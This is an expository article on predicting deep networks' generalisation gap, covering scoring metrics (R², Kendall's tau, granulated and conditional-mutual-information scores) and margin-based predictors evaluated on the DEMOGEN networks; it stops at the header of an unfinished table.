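# Predicting the generalisation gap of trained deep networks from margins, weights and topology

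## What is the generalisation gap, and how is a prediction of it scored?

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, arranged in successive layers. Training adjusts the weights until the network answers correctly on a set of labelled examples. Most of the networks in this subject are small image classifiers: the input is a picture, the output is one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Training accuracy is the share of training images that the network labels correctly. Test accuracy is the same share on images that played no part in training. The generalisation gap is the difference between them:

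$$g = a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{test}}$$

A network with 100% training accuracy and 86% test accuracy has a gap of 14 percentage points, or 0.14. Some papers subtract training error from test error, which gives the same number because error is one minus accuracy. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) uses the error form in the rules of a contest for code that ranks networks by their gap. Strictly, the quantity of interest is accuracy over every image the network could meet, and a test set only samples those images. With 10,000 test images and a test accuracy of 86%, the sampling error is about a third of a percentage point, which limits how precisely anyone can check a predicted gap.

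Training accuracy and training loss (the number that training drives down) don't determine the gap, because a large network can bring both to their best values whatever the labels are. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, first with the true labels and then with random ones. One network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% training accuracy both times, but its test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78%, which is chance, with the random ones. The gap grew from about 14 points to about 90 with the same architecture and training settings. When the researchers corrupted only some of the labels, training error stayed at zero and test error rose steadily with the share corrupted. On ImageNet, which has a million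 images in 1,000 classes, a larger network still fitted 95.20% of random labels.

The experiment also undermines the older explanation of small gaps. Classical learning theory bounds the gap by the capacity of a model class, meaning the range of functions that an architecture could learn. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, is the average success of the best function in the class at matching random labels. Networks match random labels almost perfectly, so their Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum of 1 and the resulting bound is trivial. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if the effective class were simple, random labels would have produced high training error, which they did not. Regularisation, meaning settings that discourage memorising, does not explain small gaps either. Zhang and colleagues' network already reached 85.75% test accuracy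 without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping of the images, and adding both raised it only to 89.05%. Anything that predicts the gap therefore has to depend on the particular weights that training found, or on how the network treats its particular data.

A labelled test set measures the gap directly, but many researchers want to predict it in order to understand generalisation. If some number computed from the weights and the training data follows the gap across many networks, it is a candidate for the property that makes networks generalise. Prediction would also help people who have trained hundreds of networks, or who run an automated search over network designs, and have to choose among them. Every labelled image set aside for choosing is lost to training, which matters where labels are scarce. Reusing a test set also makes it less reliable, because each time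 a developer compares networks on the same images and keeps the winner, part of the winner's lead is luck on those images. After many rounds, the set overstates accuracy. Finally, according to the competition document, a differentiable measure could be used directly in the training objective to push the network towards a smaller gap.

### Networks as data points

Each data point in this prediction task is a whole trained network, and its label is its generalisation gap. Researchers build a collection of networks by choosing several hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, and training one network for each combination of values. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) varied seven: depth (the number of layers), width (the number of units in a layer), batch size (the number of images used for each update of the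 weights), learning rate (the size of the update), weight decay, dropout (switching off random units during training) and optimiser (the rule for making updates). Three values of each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

A collection of trained networks is useful only if their generalisation gaps differ. For the kinds of network in the 2020 competition, two networks with the same architecture and regularisation that both reached 100% training accuracy could differ by up to 20 percentage points in test accuracy because of the optimiser, learning rate or batch size.

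Some methods use only the weights, while others also pass the training images through the network and record what happens inside it. The competition gave each entrant's code the training set and a trained network, and the code had to return one real number, ideally larger for networks with larger gaps. The code had no access to the test images or the choice of optimiser.

A number of this kind is a generalisation measure. It can put networks in order, but it has no units: a value of 3.7 does not translate into a gap of so many points. For that one needs a predictor, a regression fitted on networks whose gaps are already known. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, use the simplest form,

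$$\hat g = \mathbf a^{\top}\phi(\boldsymbol\theta) + b,$$

where $\boldsymbol\theta$ is a list of measures computed from one network, $\phi$ is either the identity or a logarithm taken entry by entry, and least squares over the collection sets the coefficients $\mathbf a$ and $b$. A predictor thus has a training set of its own, made of networks, and can overfit it.

### Size, order and accuracy

"Predicting generalisation" covers three tasks that papers often blur. The most demanding is to estimate the size of the gap, as the regression above does. A weaker task is to rank networks by gap without estimating its size, which is all the competition required. The third is to predict test accuracy, and a network with a smaller gap can have lower test accuracy. For example, a network with 70% training accuracy and 68% test accuracy has a gap of only 2 points, but it is a worse classifier than one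 with 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy, whose gap is 20 points.

The conflict disappears when every network fits its training data. If $a_{\text{train}} = 1$, then $g = 1 - a_{\text{test}}$, so ranking by gap is ranking by test accuracy in reverse, and an estimate of one quantity is an estimate of the other. Near-perfect fitting is nearly as good. For two networks,

$$g_1 - g_2 = (a_{\text{train},1} - a_{\text{train},2}) - (a_{\text{test},1} - a_{\text{test},2}).$$

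If every training accuracy lies between 99% and 100%, the first bracket is at most one point in size. The two rankings can then disagree only about networks whose test accuracies are within a point of each other.

A second reason most collections for ranking aim at this regime is that differences in training loss can otherwise predict the gap. When Jiang and Neyshabur's team stopped training after a fixed number of steps, some networks had fitted the data further than others, and the training loss alone predicted the gap well. They instead stopped at a fixed cross-entropy loss of 0.01 and discarded networks that never reached it. Small differences in loss remained, because checking the loss on all the training data after every update would take too much computation, and these differences still correlated weakly with the gap. Small differences also remained in the competition. On its forum,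 charlesmartin14 (2020) objected in *explain the baseline behavior* that the networks did not reach the 100% training accuracy described in the rules. An organiser agreed, and thought that all of them were above 99%.

### Scoring an estimate of size

The usual score for a predicted gap is the coefficient of determination, R². For $m$ networks with true gaps $g_j$, predicted gaps $\hat g_j$ and mean true gap $\bar g$,

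$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m} (\hat g_j - g_j)^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} (g_j - \bar g)^2}.$$

R² is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one that guesses the mean gap for every network. It lies between 0 and 1 on the networks used to fit the regression, but it can be negative on unseen networks, where a bad predictor can do worse than the mean. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues split their collection into ten parts, fitted the regression on nine, scored it on the tenth, and averaged the scores over the ten possible choices. The held-out networks come from the same collection as the rest and have the same range of settings, so a high score is evidence that the regression will work on similar new networks, but much weaker evidence that it will work on new architectures or datasets.

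R² depends on the variance of the true gaps in a collection of networks, so R² values from different collections are not directly comparable. Suppose a predictor has a root-mean-square error of 2 points. If the gaps in the collection have a standard deviation of 10 points, R² is 1 − 4/100 = 0.96. If the standard deviation is 2.5 points, the same error gives 1 − 4/6.25 = 0.36. Including some networks with very large gaps therefore raises R² even if the predictor's error stays the same.

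Adjusted R² deals with a different problem: a regression with many inputs fits its own data well by accident. With $n$ networks and $p$ inputs,

$$\bar R^2 = 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}.$$

The 2018 predictor uses five statistics from each of four layers, so $p = 20$. With 50 networks, an R² of 0.90 falls to 0.83 after the adjustment; with 200 networks, it falls only to 0.89. Adjusted R² corrects for the number of inputs, but it doesn't use held-out networks, so it doesn't test whether the fitted relation holds elsewhere.

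### Scoring an order

For rankings the basic score is Kendall's τ, which goes through every pair of networks and asks whether the measure and the gap agree on which of the two is larger. For a set $\mathcal T$ of networks, each with a measure $\mu$ and a gap $g$,

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathcal T|(|\mathcal T|-1)} \sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} \operatorname{sgn}(\mu_i-\mu_j)\,\operatorname{sgn}(g_i-g_j).$$

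Kendall's τ gives each pair of networks a 1 if the measure and the generalisation gap rank them in the same order, a −1 if the orders are opposite and a 0 if there is a tie, then averages over all pairs. It runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.4 means the measure orders 70% of pairs correctly.

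The trouble with τ is that one hyperparameter can produce most of it. Deeper networks in these collections usually have smaller gaps. Any number that happens to shrink with depth will then agree with the gap on most pairs, even if it contains nothing about generalisation beyond the depth, which anyone could have read off the architecture. The granulated Kendall's coefficient, from the 2019 study, is an attempt to remove this free credit. It compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter. Let hyperparameter $i$ take values in a set $\Theta_i$, for $i = 1,\dots,n$. Fix all the others at some combination of values, compute τ among the few networks that differ only in hyperparameter $i$, and average over all $m_i$ combinations of the others:

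$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{m_i} \sum_{\text{other settings}} \tau\big(\text{networks differing only in } i\big), \qquad m_i = \prod_{k \neq i} |\Theta_k|.$$

The granulated coefficient is the mean of these scores over the hyperparameters:

$$\Psi = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi_i.$$

Six invented networks show how much τ and Ψ can differ. They cover three depths and two batch sizes, and all have 100% training accuracy.

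| Network | Depth | Batch size | Measure μ | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 32 | 9.2 | 20 |
| B | 2 | 128 | 9.0 | 22 |
| C | 4 | 32 | 6.1 | 14 |
| D | 4 | 128 | 5.8 | 16 |
| E | 8 | 32 | 3.3 | 8 |
| F | 8 | 128 | 3.0 | 10 |

The six networks form 15 pairs. In the 12 pairs that differ in depth, the shallower network has both the larger measure and the larger gap. The other three pairs, A–B, C–D and E–F, share a depth, and the measure ranks them incorrectly because the network with the larger batch has the larger gap but the smaller measure. So τ = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6, which would look strong in a results table.

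The granulated version scores each axis separately and averages the results. The depth axis has two groups, (A, C, E) and (B, D, F), and the measure orders both perfectly, so $\psi_{\text{depth}} = 1$. The batch-size axis has three groups of two, and the measure reverses the order in each, so $\psi_{\text{batch}} = -1$. The mean is Ψ = 0.

Ψ is zero in this example only because the batch-size score is −1, the lowest possible. Depth is one of the axes in the average, so a measure that only tracks depth still scores 1 on that axis. Had the measure been random within each depth, $\psi_{\text{batch}}$ would have been about 0 on average and Ψ about 0.5. The correction works better when a collection varies many hyperparameters, because depth then makes up less of the average. For their collection, which varies seven, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues calculated that a measure that tracked depth and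 was otherwise random would reach a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11. Later audits of dozens of measures rely on the granulated coefficient for this reason.

### The conditional mutual information score

The 2020 competition went a step further. It kept the granulated coefficient as a cheap check and ranked the entries by another number, the conditional mutual information (CMI) score, which also comes from the 2019 study. Mutual information is a quantity from information theory: how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Here both variables are answers to yes-or-no questions about a pair of networks. For networks with settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$, define

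$$V_\mu = \operatorname{sgn}(\mu(\theta)-\mu(\theta')), \qquad V_g = \operatorname{sgn}(g(\theta)-g(\theta')).$$

The calculation in the competition document starts by choosing a set $\mathcal O$ of hyperparameters to treat as known. The set may be empty, or it may be, say, learning rate and depth. The networks then fall into groups $\mathcal O_k$ that share the same values of everything in $\mathcal O$; two learning rates and two depths make four groups. Within group $k$, let $s_k(a,b)$ be the share of pairs with $V_g=a$ and $V_\mu=b$, where $a$ and $b$ are each $+1$ or $-1$. Let $q_k(a)$ be the share with $V_g=a$, whatever the measure does, and $r_k(b)$ the share with $V_\mu=b$, whatever the gap does. Counting pairs gives all of these, and the mutual information in the group is

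$$I_k=\sum_{a,b=\pm1} s_k(a,b)\,\log\frac{s_k(a,b)}{q_k(a)\,r_k(b)}.$$

All groups count equally, each with weight $p_c = 1/\prod_{i\in\mathcal O}|\Theta_i|$, so that

$$I(V_g,V_\mu\mid\mathcal O)=\sum_k p_c\, I_k.$$

Some orderings are harder to guess than others, and the next step allows for it by dividing by the uncertainty that was there to begin with, the conditional entropy of $V_g$:

$$H(V_g\mid\mathcal O) = -\sum_k p_c\sum_{a=\pm1} q_k(a)\log q_k(a), \qquad \hat I = \frac{I(V_g,V_\mu\mid\mathcal O)}{H(V_g\mid\mathcal O)}.$$

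(The competition document prints the entropy without its minus sign; the 2019 paper has it.) The ratio lies between 0 and 1. The score for one task, meaning one family of networks on one dataset, is the smallest ratio over all the conditioning sets:

$$J(\mu)=\min_{\mathcal O}\hat I(V_g,V_\mu\mid\mathcal O).$$

To save computation, the organisers limit the number of hyperparameters in $\mathcal O$. The limit in the 2019 study is two. Conditioning on every hyperparameter is impossible because each group would hold a single network, leaving no pairs to count. The final score is the average of $J$ over the tasks, which the competition's software prints multiplied by 100.

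The score takes the minimum because the 2019 study based it on an algorithm for inferring causal graphs, which keeps a link between two variables only if no set of other variables makes them independent. If a measure adds no information about the gap once the depth and learning rate are known, that is enough to rule it out. In the forum thread *Confusion About Contest Metric*, rjohnson0186 (2020) questioned the causal language, arguing that a number computed after training cannot cause the gap and that causal claims need interventions. The organiser replied that the term was meant statistically and that hyperparameters presumably affect the gap through some unknown quantity, for which entrants were proposing candidates. Both agreed that judging a measure by its worst case was reasonable. Still, a high score shows only that a measure has information about the ordering beyond the listed hyperparameters,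 not that changing the measure would change the gap.

CMI also differs from a success rate. A forum user, gjin (2020), in *Problem about Mutual Information*, compared two hypothetical measures that each order 90 of 100 pairs correctly. The first has zero mutual information because it gives the same answer for every pair, and that answer is correct for 90 of them. The second sometimes gives the minority answer, is right half the time when it does, and scores 0.09 bits before normalisation. The same user noted that the scoring code fills separate tables for pairs that mix two values of a known hyperparameter, such as depth 6 and depth 9. If the deeper network always has the smaller gap, every pair in that table has the same true answer, so the table adds nothing to the score, even for a measure that predicts the effect of depth correctly.

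The score also ignores direction. Return to the six networks and count each pair in both orders. With nothing known, the measure and the gap agree in 24 of 30 cases, and the normalised information is 0.28. With depth known, each group has only two networks, and the measure is wrong about every one. Being reliably wrong is as informative as being reliably right, so the ratio is 1. With batch size known the order is perfect and the ratio is again 1. The minimum is 0.28, a high score for a measure whose granulated coefficient is zero. (Groups of two prove little, since a single pair always gives a ratio of 1 if there is no tie. Real collections have larger groups.)

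charlesmartin14 ran into the same property on the competition's public data. Using the training accuracy itself as the measure gave a printed score of 7.6, against 5.5 for the organisers' baseline based on sharpness, which is how quickly the training loss rises when the weights move. Yet the rank correlations of training accuracy within subsets of the networks were mostly negative, while those of the sharpness baseline were strongly positive in most. The organiser confirmed that the score looks only at information content. A user who wants to pick the better of two networks has to find out separately which way a high-scoring measure points.

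The 2019 study provides a reference point for CMI scores by scoring the true gap after adding random noise to it. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points (0.02) gave a τ of 0.714 and a CMI score of 0.164, while noise of 5 points gave a τ of 0.438 and a CMI score of 0.050. Purely random numbers had a CMI score of 0.0001. In that collection, then, a CMI score of 0.05, or 5 on the competition's printed scale, is about what one would get from knowing every network's gap to within 5 points or so.

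## How do distances to the decision boundary predict the gap?

A support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary, which consists of the points $\mathbf x$ where $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x-b=0$. A point's distance from this boundary is $|\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x-b|/\lVert\mathbf w\rVert$. Training chooses $\mathbf w$ and $b$ to maximise the distance from the boundary to the nearest training points, which is called the margin. For example, if every training image is at least 3 units from the boundary, any new image within 3 units of a training image gets the same label as that image. According to the Google research blog post *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Neural Networks* (Jiang, 2019), margins are closely related to how well shallow models like this one generalise. Theorists had extended the idea to deep networks and proved upper bounds on the gap, but these bounds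 had not made the gap much easier to predict.

A deep network's decision boundary is curved, and no formula gives the distance from a point to it. One option is to measure the margin at the output, where it is a difference between scores. Another is to treat the boundary as flat near each point.

### Margins at the output

For an image $\mathbf x$ with true class $y$, the output margin is

$$m(\mathbf x)=f_y(\mathbf x)-\max_{j\neq y}f_j(\mathbf x),$$

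where $f_j$ is the network's score for class $j$. A picture of a cat that scores 7 for cat and 4 for dog, the runner-up, has an output margin of 3. Multiply the last layer's weights by 10 and the margin becomes 30, although every image keeps its label. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, found that raw output margins reveal little. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with true labels and again with random ones. The two sets of output margins had similar distributions, though only the first network had learned anything that carries over to new images.

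Their remedy is to divide the margin by a measure of how steeply the outputs can change. The spectral norm of a weight matrix, $\lVert A\rVert_\sigma$, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Multiply the spectral norms of all the layers, with a factor $\rho_i$ for the steepness of each activation function, and the product $K$ limits the whole network: moving the input by a distance $r$ moves the vector of scores by at most $Kr$. The difference between two scores then changes by at most $\sqrt2\,Kr$. So an image with output margin $m$ keeps its label until it has moved at least $m/(\sqrt2\,K)$, and dividing by $K$ turns a score difference into a guaranteed distance in input space. Bartlett and colleagues' full divisor, the spectral complexity, also includes a correction for how far each layer's weights $A_i$ lie from a reference matrix $M_i$, which is zero for a plain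 network:

$$R_A=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\rho_i\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\lVert A_i^\top-M_i^\top\rVert_{2,1}^{2/3}}{\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma^{2/3}}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

(The norm in the numerator adds up the lengths of a matrix's columns.) Their theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ training examples, every such network and every threshold $\gamma>0$ satisfy

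$$\Pr[\text{wrong label}]\;\le\;\hat{\mathcal R}_\gamma+\tilde{\mathcal O}\!\left(\frac{\lVert X\rVert_2\,R_A}{\gamma n}\ln W+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal R}_\gamma$ is at most the share of training examples with an output margin of $\gamma$ or less, $X$ holds the training inputs, $W$ is the largest layer size, and $\tilde{\mathcal O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Raising $\gamma$ shrinks the second term but can put more training examples below the threshold. Both terms can be small only if the network's margins are large compared with $R_A$, so the natural quantity to plot is $m(\mathbf x)$ divided by $R_A\lVert X\rVert_2/n$.

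After this division, the random-label network's margins became clearly smaller than the true-label network's. The margins for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that almost any method classifies well, were much larger than those for CIFAR-10. Those for CIFAR-100, which divides similar photographs into 100 classes, were about the same as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. The weights kept growing throughout training, but the normalised margins settled. Weight decay did not visibly change them, which fits its small effect on test accuracy. Bartlett and colleagues read these comparisons off plots, and most are between datasets for one architecture. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error.

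Output margins can also rank networks by test error when the networks share a dataset and an architecture. For *Distribution of Classification Margins*, Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021) trained 100 five-layer networks to tell cars from birds, changing only the spread of the random starting weights. They divided each network's output margins by the product of its layer norms, sorted the 10,000 training images by margin and took the area under the resulting curve. When they grouped the networks in tens, the groups with larger areas had lower test error, and networks with more images close to the minimum margin had higher test error. Both their theoretical argument and their experiment cover only different solutions found by the same architecture.

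### Margins inside the network

Jiang and colleagues moved the measurement to the hidden layers. They reasoned that one can cut a network at any layer and treat the part before the cut as a feature extractor and the part after it as a classifier of those features, so every cut has a decision boundary and therefore a margin. In their example, three convolutional networks all fit CIFAR-10 almost perfectly but reach 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1% accuracy on the test set. From the worst network to the best, the hidden-layer margins grow while the input margins shrink slightly, so the input margins alone would have given the wrong ranking.

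The method starts with an approximate distance. Let $\mathbf x^l$ be the vector of activations that an image produces at layer $l$, with $l=0$ for the image itself. The boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is where their scores tie, $f_i=f_j$. Write $s=f_i-f_j$ for the difference between the two scores, seen as a function of the activations at layer $l$. A small displacement $\boldsymbol\delta$ changes it to roughly $s(\mathbf x^l)+\nabla s(\mathbf x^l)\cdot\boldsymbol\delta$, where $\nabla s$ is the difference between the gradients of the two scores. The shortest displacement that brings this to zero runs straight along that gradient difference, and its length is

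$$d(\mathbf x^l)=\frac{s(\mathbf x^l)}{\lVert\nabla s(\mathbf x^l)\rVert_2}.$$

The formula is exact for a support vector machine, but for a deep network it is a first-order (Taylor) approximation, accurate only if the gradient stays about the same all the way to the boundary. Jiang and colleagues took it from earlier work on training networks for large margins. One forward and one backward pass give the distances at every layer for one image.

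In the formula $i$ is always the true class and $j$ the highest-scoring other class, so the distance is negative for an image that the network gets wrong. Jiang and colleagues discard those images, mainly because the method later takes logarithms, which negative numbers don't have. They also cite earlier theory suggesting that using only the correctly classified points may give better bounds when those points are the great majority. Discarding the misclassified images made little difference to predicting the gap. Without logarithms, keeping them moved the 10-fold R² from 0.84 to 0.86 on one group of networks, from 0.66 to 0.61 on another and from 0.87 to 0.89 on the third.

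The next step is normalisation. In networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, one can multiply a layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing any output. The distances at that layer would still grow tenfold. To cancel this, Jiang and colleagues compute the variance of each activation over the training set and add the variances up, which gives the total variation of the layer:

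$$\nu(\mathbf x^l)=\operatorname{tr}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}(\mathbf x^l_k-\bar{\mathbf x}^l)(\mathbf x^l_k-\bar{\mathbf x}^l)^{\top}\Big),\qquad \hat d(\mathbf x^l_k)=\frac{d(\mathbf x^l_k)}{\sqrt{\nu(\mathbf x^l)}}.$$

Suppose the score difference at some layer is 2 and the gradient difference has norm 4, so the distance is 0.5. If the total variation is 25, the normalised margin is 0.5/√25 = 0.1. Rescaling the layer by 10 as above leaves the scores unchanged but makes the activations ten times larger, so the gradient norm falls to 0.4 and the distance rises to 5. The total variation rises a hundredfold to 2,500, so the normalised margin is still 5/√2,500 = 0.1.

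Each layer now has tens of thousands of normalised margins, one per correctly classified image. Jiang and colleagues reduce them to the five numbers of a box plot: the median, the two quartiles and two "fences" that mark where outliers begin. Each fence lies beyond its quartile by 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles. If the quartiles are 0.05 and 0.20, the upper fence is 0.20 + 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.425. The lower fence would be negative, so it becomes zero. They do this at the input and at three evenly spaced hidden layers, which gives 20 numbers whether the network has nine layers or 32.

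Finally they take the logarithm of each number and fit the linear predictor from the previous section by least squares. A weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product,

$$\hat g=b+\sum_{k=1}^{20}a_k\log\theta_k=b+\log\prod_{k=1}^{20}\theta_k^{a_k},$$

so the fit combines margins from different layers by multiplying powers of them, where a fit on the raw numbers would add them.

### The scores on 756 networks

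Jiang and colleagues tested the predictor on three groups of image classifiers and released all 756 networks as the Deep Model Generalization dataset (DEMOGEN). The first group has 216 nine-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with three widths, three dropout rates and three strengths of weight decay. Batch normalisation (rescaling of activations within each batch) and data augmentation (random shifts and flips of the images) are each on or off. The second group has 216 residual networks of 32 layers (ResNet-32), also trained on CIFAR-10. Residual networks have shortcut connections that let activations skip layers. The third group has 324 ResNet-32s trained on CIFAR-100. The gaps run from 1 to 35 points in the first group, 6 to 13.5 in the second and 1 to 75 in the third.

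The table gives adjusted R², then 10-fold R², for the full predictor, versions with something changed or removed, and three rival margin measures.

| Predictor | CNN, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: 20 box-plot statistics, normalised, log | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| First five moments in place of the box plot | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.94 / 0.92 |
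| No normalisation | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.95 / 0.94 |
| No logarithm | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.77 / 0.66 | 0.91 / 0.87 |
| Best single layer (5 numbers) | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.44 / 0.33 | 0.95 / 0.94 |
| Best 4 of the 20 numbers | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Best single statistic, at all four layers | 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.53 / 0.41 | 0.80 / 0.78 |
| Spectrally normalised output margins | 0.73 / 0.70 | not run | not run |
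| Input margin from the Jacobian | 0.42 / negative | 0.20 / negative | 0.47 / negative |
| Large-margin training loss | 0.35 / negative | 0.68 / negative | 0.74 / negative |

An R² of 0.90 on held-out networks means the typical error is about 0.32 ($\sqrt{0.10}$) of the standard deviation of the gaps, and an R² of 0.81 means it is about 0.44 of the standard deviation. The R² is lower for the CIFAR-10 residual networks partly because their gaps span a narrow range, from 6 to 13.5 points. The standard deviation of gaps in that range is at most 3.75 points, so the typical error is at most about 1.6 points.

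Leaving out layers weakens the prediction most, but only for residual networks on CIFAR-10. There the best single layer explains a third of the variance in the gap, while all four layers together explain four-fifths. On CIFAR-100 the first hidden layer measured is almost enough by itself, with a 10-fold R² of 0.94, while the last reaches only 0.53. On CIFAR-10 the last layer is the best single layer in both groups. Somebody with a new kind of network would therefore not know in advance which layer to use. *Maximize margins for robust splicing detection* (2025), a study of detectors for spliced photographs, found a third pattern, in which margins at the first and last hidden layers correlated with the gap over 20 image domains but those in the middle did not.

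Normalisation matters less than one might expect from the argument for it. Dropping it lowers the 10-fold R² by 0.02 to 0.07. The logarithm may explain why. Rescaling a layer adds the same constant to the logarithms of all five of its statistics, so if the layer's five coefficients add up to zero, the scale cancels without normalisation. The published coefficients for the convolutional networks nearly add up to zero at each layer. At the input they are −0.002, 0.458, −1.60, 2.41 and −1.29, which sum to about −0.02, and the sums at the other three layers are 0.05, −0.07 and −0.04. The regression therefore responds strongly to ratios between quartiles, meaning the shape of the margin distribution, and only mildly to its overall size. Doubling every margin at every layer lowers the predicted gap by about 5.6 points. This is the direction one would expect from support vector machines, but single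 coefficients mean little, because the quartiles of one distribution rise and fall together.

The end of the distribution that matters most also varies. When Jiang and colleagues tested the 20 statistics one at a time, the lower fence had the strongest relation to the gap at all four layers of the convolutional networks. For ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, the upper fence at the first hidden layer measured had the strongest relation. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), a benchmark, still includes a score based on small margins, which grows as the lower tail of the margins shrinks.

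Of the three rivals, Bartlett and colleagues' margins give the fairest comparison. Jiang and colleagues fitted the same five statistics of the spectrally normalised output margins in the same way, which gave 0.73 and 0.70, compared with 0.86 and 0.84 for five statistics from their own best layer. They did not run the spectral version on residual networks, where it needs carefully chosen reference matrices. They concede that the spectral margin comes from a theorem meant to give a valid upper bound, not a close estimate. The other two rivals, an input margin computed from the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the image) and a loss function that rewards large margins, did worse than guessing the mean gap on held-out networks in all three groups.

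### Gap or accuracy

Many DEMOGEN networks do not fit their training data, because Jiang and colleagues used weight decay strong enough to lower training accuracy in order to get small gaps. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) report in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* that only 162 of the 216 CIFAR-10 residual networks reach a training accuracy of 97%. A method can therefore predict these networks' test accuracy well but their gap only moderately. With misclassified images kept and no logarithm, the same 20 margin statistics predicted test accuracy with a 10-fold R² of 0.96 and the gap with an R² of only 0.61. Misclassified images have negative margins, so keeping them gives the statistics information about training accuracy, which predicts test accuracy well in this group. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) measured a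 Kendall's τ between training and test accuracy of 0.83, 0.77 and 0.64 for the narrow, medium and wide versions, respectively.

Zhang, Gupta and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network, a system that learns to produce new images resembling its training set, and measured each DEMOGEN classifier's accuracy on the generated images. A straight line fitted to that single number predicted test accuracy with 10-fold R² values of 0.995, 0.921 and 0.993 on the three groups. They compared these with the margin predictor's 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96, which are scores for predicting the gap. When the margin statistics are also used to predict test accuracy, they reach 0.88, 0.96 and 0.89. On that measure, the generated images predict accuracy clearly better on the first and third groups, and the margins do better on the second.

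### Copies of the same network

Jiang and colleagues trained every convolutional configuration twice and every residual one three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the images. Unterthiner and colleagues objected that these copies were not kept together when the networks were split for fitting and testing. With a random split into ten parts, about 90% of the held-out convolutional networks and 99% of the residual ones have at least one copy among the networks used for the fit. Unterthiner and colleagues found that the gap has a variance of about $10^{-5}$ between seeds and $10^{-3}$ among all the networks, or standard deviations of 0.3 and 3 percentage points. A predictor could therefore score well on a held-out network because it was fitted to a near-duplicate, though they do not show that this happens. For their own collection, made to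 predict accuracy from weights alone, they trained one network per configuration.

The inflation from the copies is limited, because a linear fit with 21 coefficients cannot store the gaps of 72 or 108 distinct configurations. In the worst case, where the copies are exact duplicates, the adjusted R² for the CIFAR-10 residual networks should be computed with 72 networks instead of 216, which lowers it from 0.87 to 0.84. For the other two groups it falls by less than 0.01. The 10-fold score could drop further, since coefficients fitted to fewer distinct networks are noisier. Repeating the 10-fold procedure on DEMOGEN with all copies of a configuration in the same part would measure the inflation directly.

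Yak, Gonzalvo and Mazzawi (2019) ran an experiment close to that test on other networks, a year before the objection. In *Towards Task and Architecture-Independent Generalization Gap Predictors*, they trained up to 13,500 small networks and scored their predictors under two splits. The first put networks with identical hyperparameters on both sides of the split, trained on differently seeded versions of the same dataset, and Unterthiner and colleagues suspect the same shortcut there. The second kept networks with identical hyperparameters on the same side. The linear predictor's R² was 0.956 under both splits, so near-duplicates were not the source of the high score in this collection.

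### One predictor for many datasets

Jiang and colleagues also fitted a single set of coefficients to several groups at once. The 10-fold R² was 0.88 for convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10, 0.95 for residual networks on both datasets, and 0.93 for all 756 networks. This suggests that margins mean something similar in the different groups. Their plots of two residual networks with the same settings are consistent with this, since the one on CIFAR-10 had larger margins at every layer and higher test accuracy than the one on CIFAR-100. But the fit for each held-out network included others from its own dataset and architecture, so none of these scores measures how well the predictor works on a new dataset or architecture.

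Yak and colleagues set out to measure this with a toy task, in which a network must classify points in a plane by which of two interleaved spirals they belong to. They varied the number of loops, the amount of noise and the number of training points (50, 100 or 200) to get 27 kinds of dataset, and used five random seeds for each, making 135 datasets. On each dataset they trained the same 100 configurations of fully connected network, with one to four hidden layers of 4, 8 or 16 units. They used a million test points per dataset, so their measurements of the true gaps were almost exact.

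They changed the margin statistics in two ways. First, they kept misclassified points and squashed all distances into a fixed range with the smooth function $\lambda\tanh(z/\lambda)$, so that extreme values could not dominate. Second, they recorded five percentiles (the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th) at every layer, including the output, so deeper networks produce longer lists. The linear predictor and a small neural network need inputs of fixed length, so they received each percentile summed over the layers, five numbers in all. The third predictor was a recurrent network, which reads the layers in order and carries a running summary forward, so it could treat early and late layers differently.

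| R² on held-out networks | Linear | Neural network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
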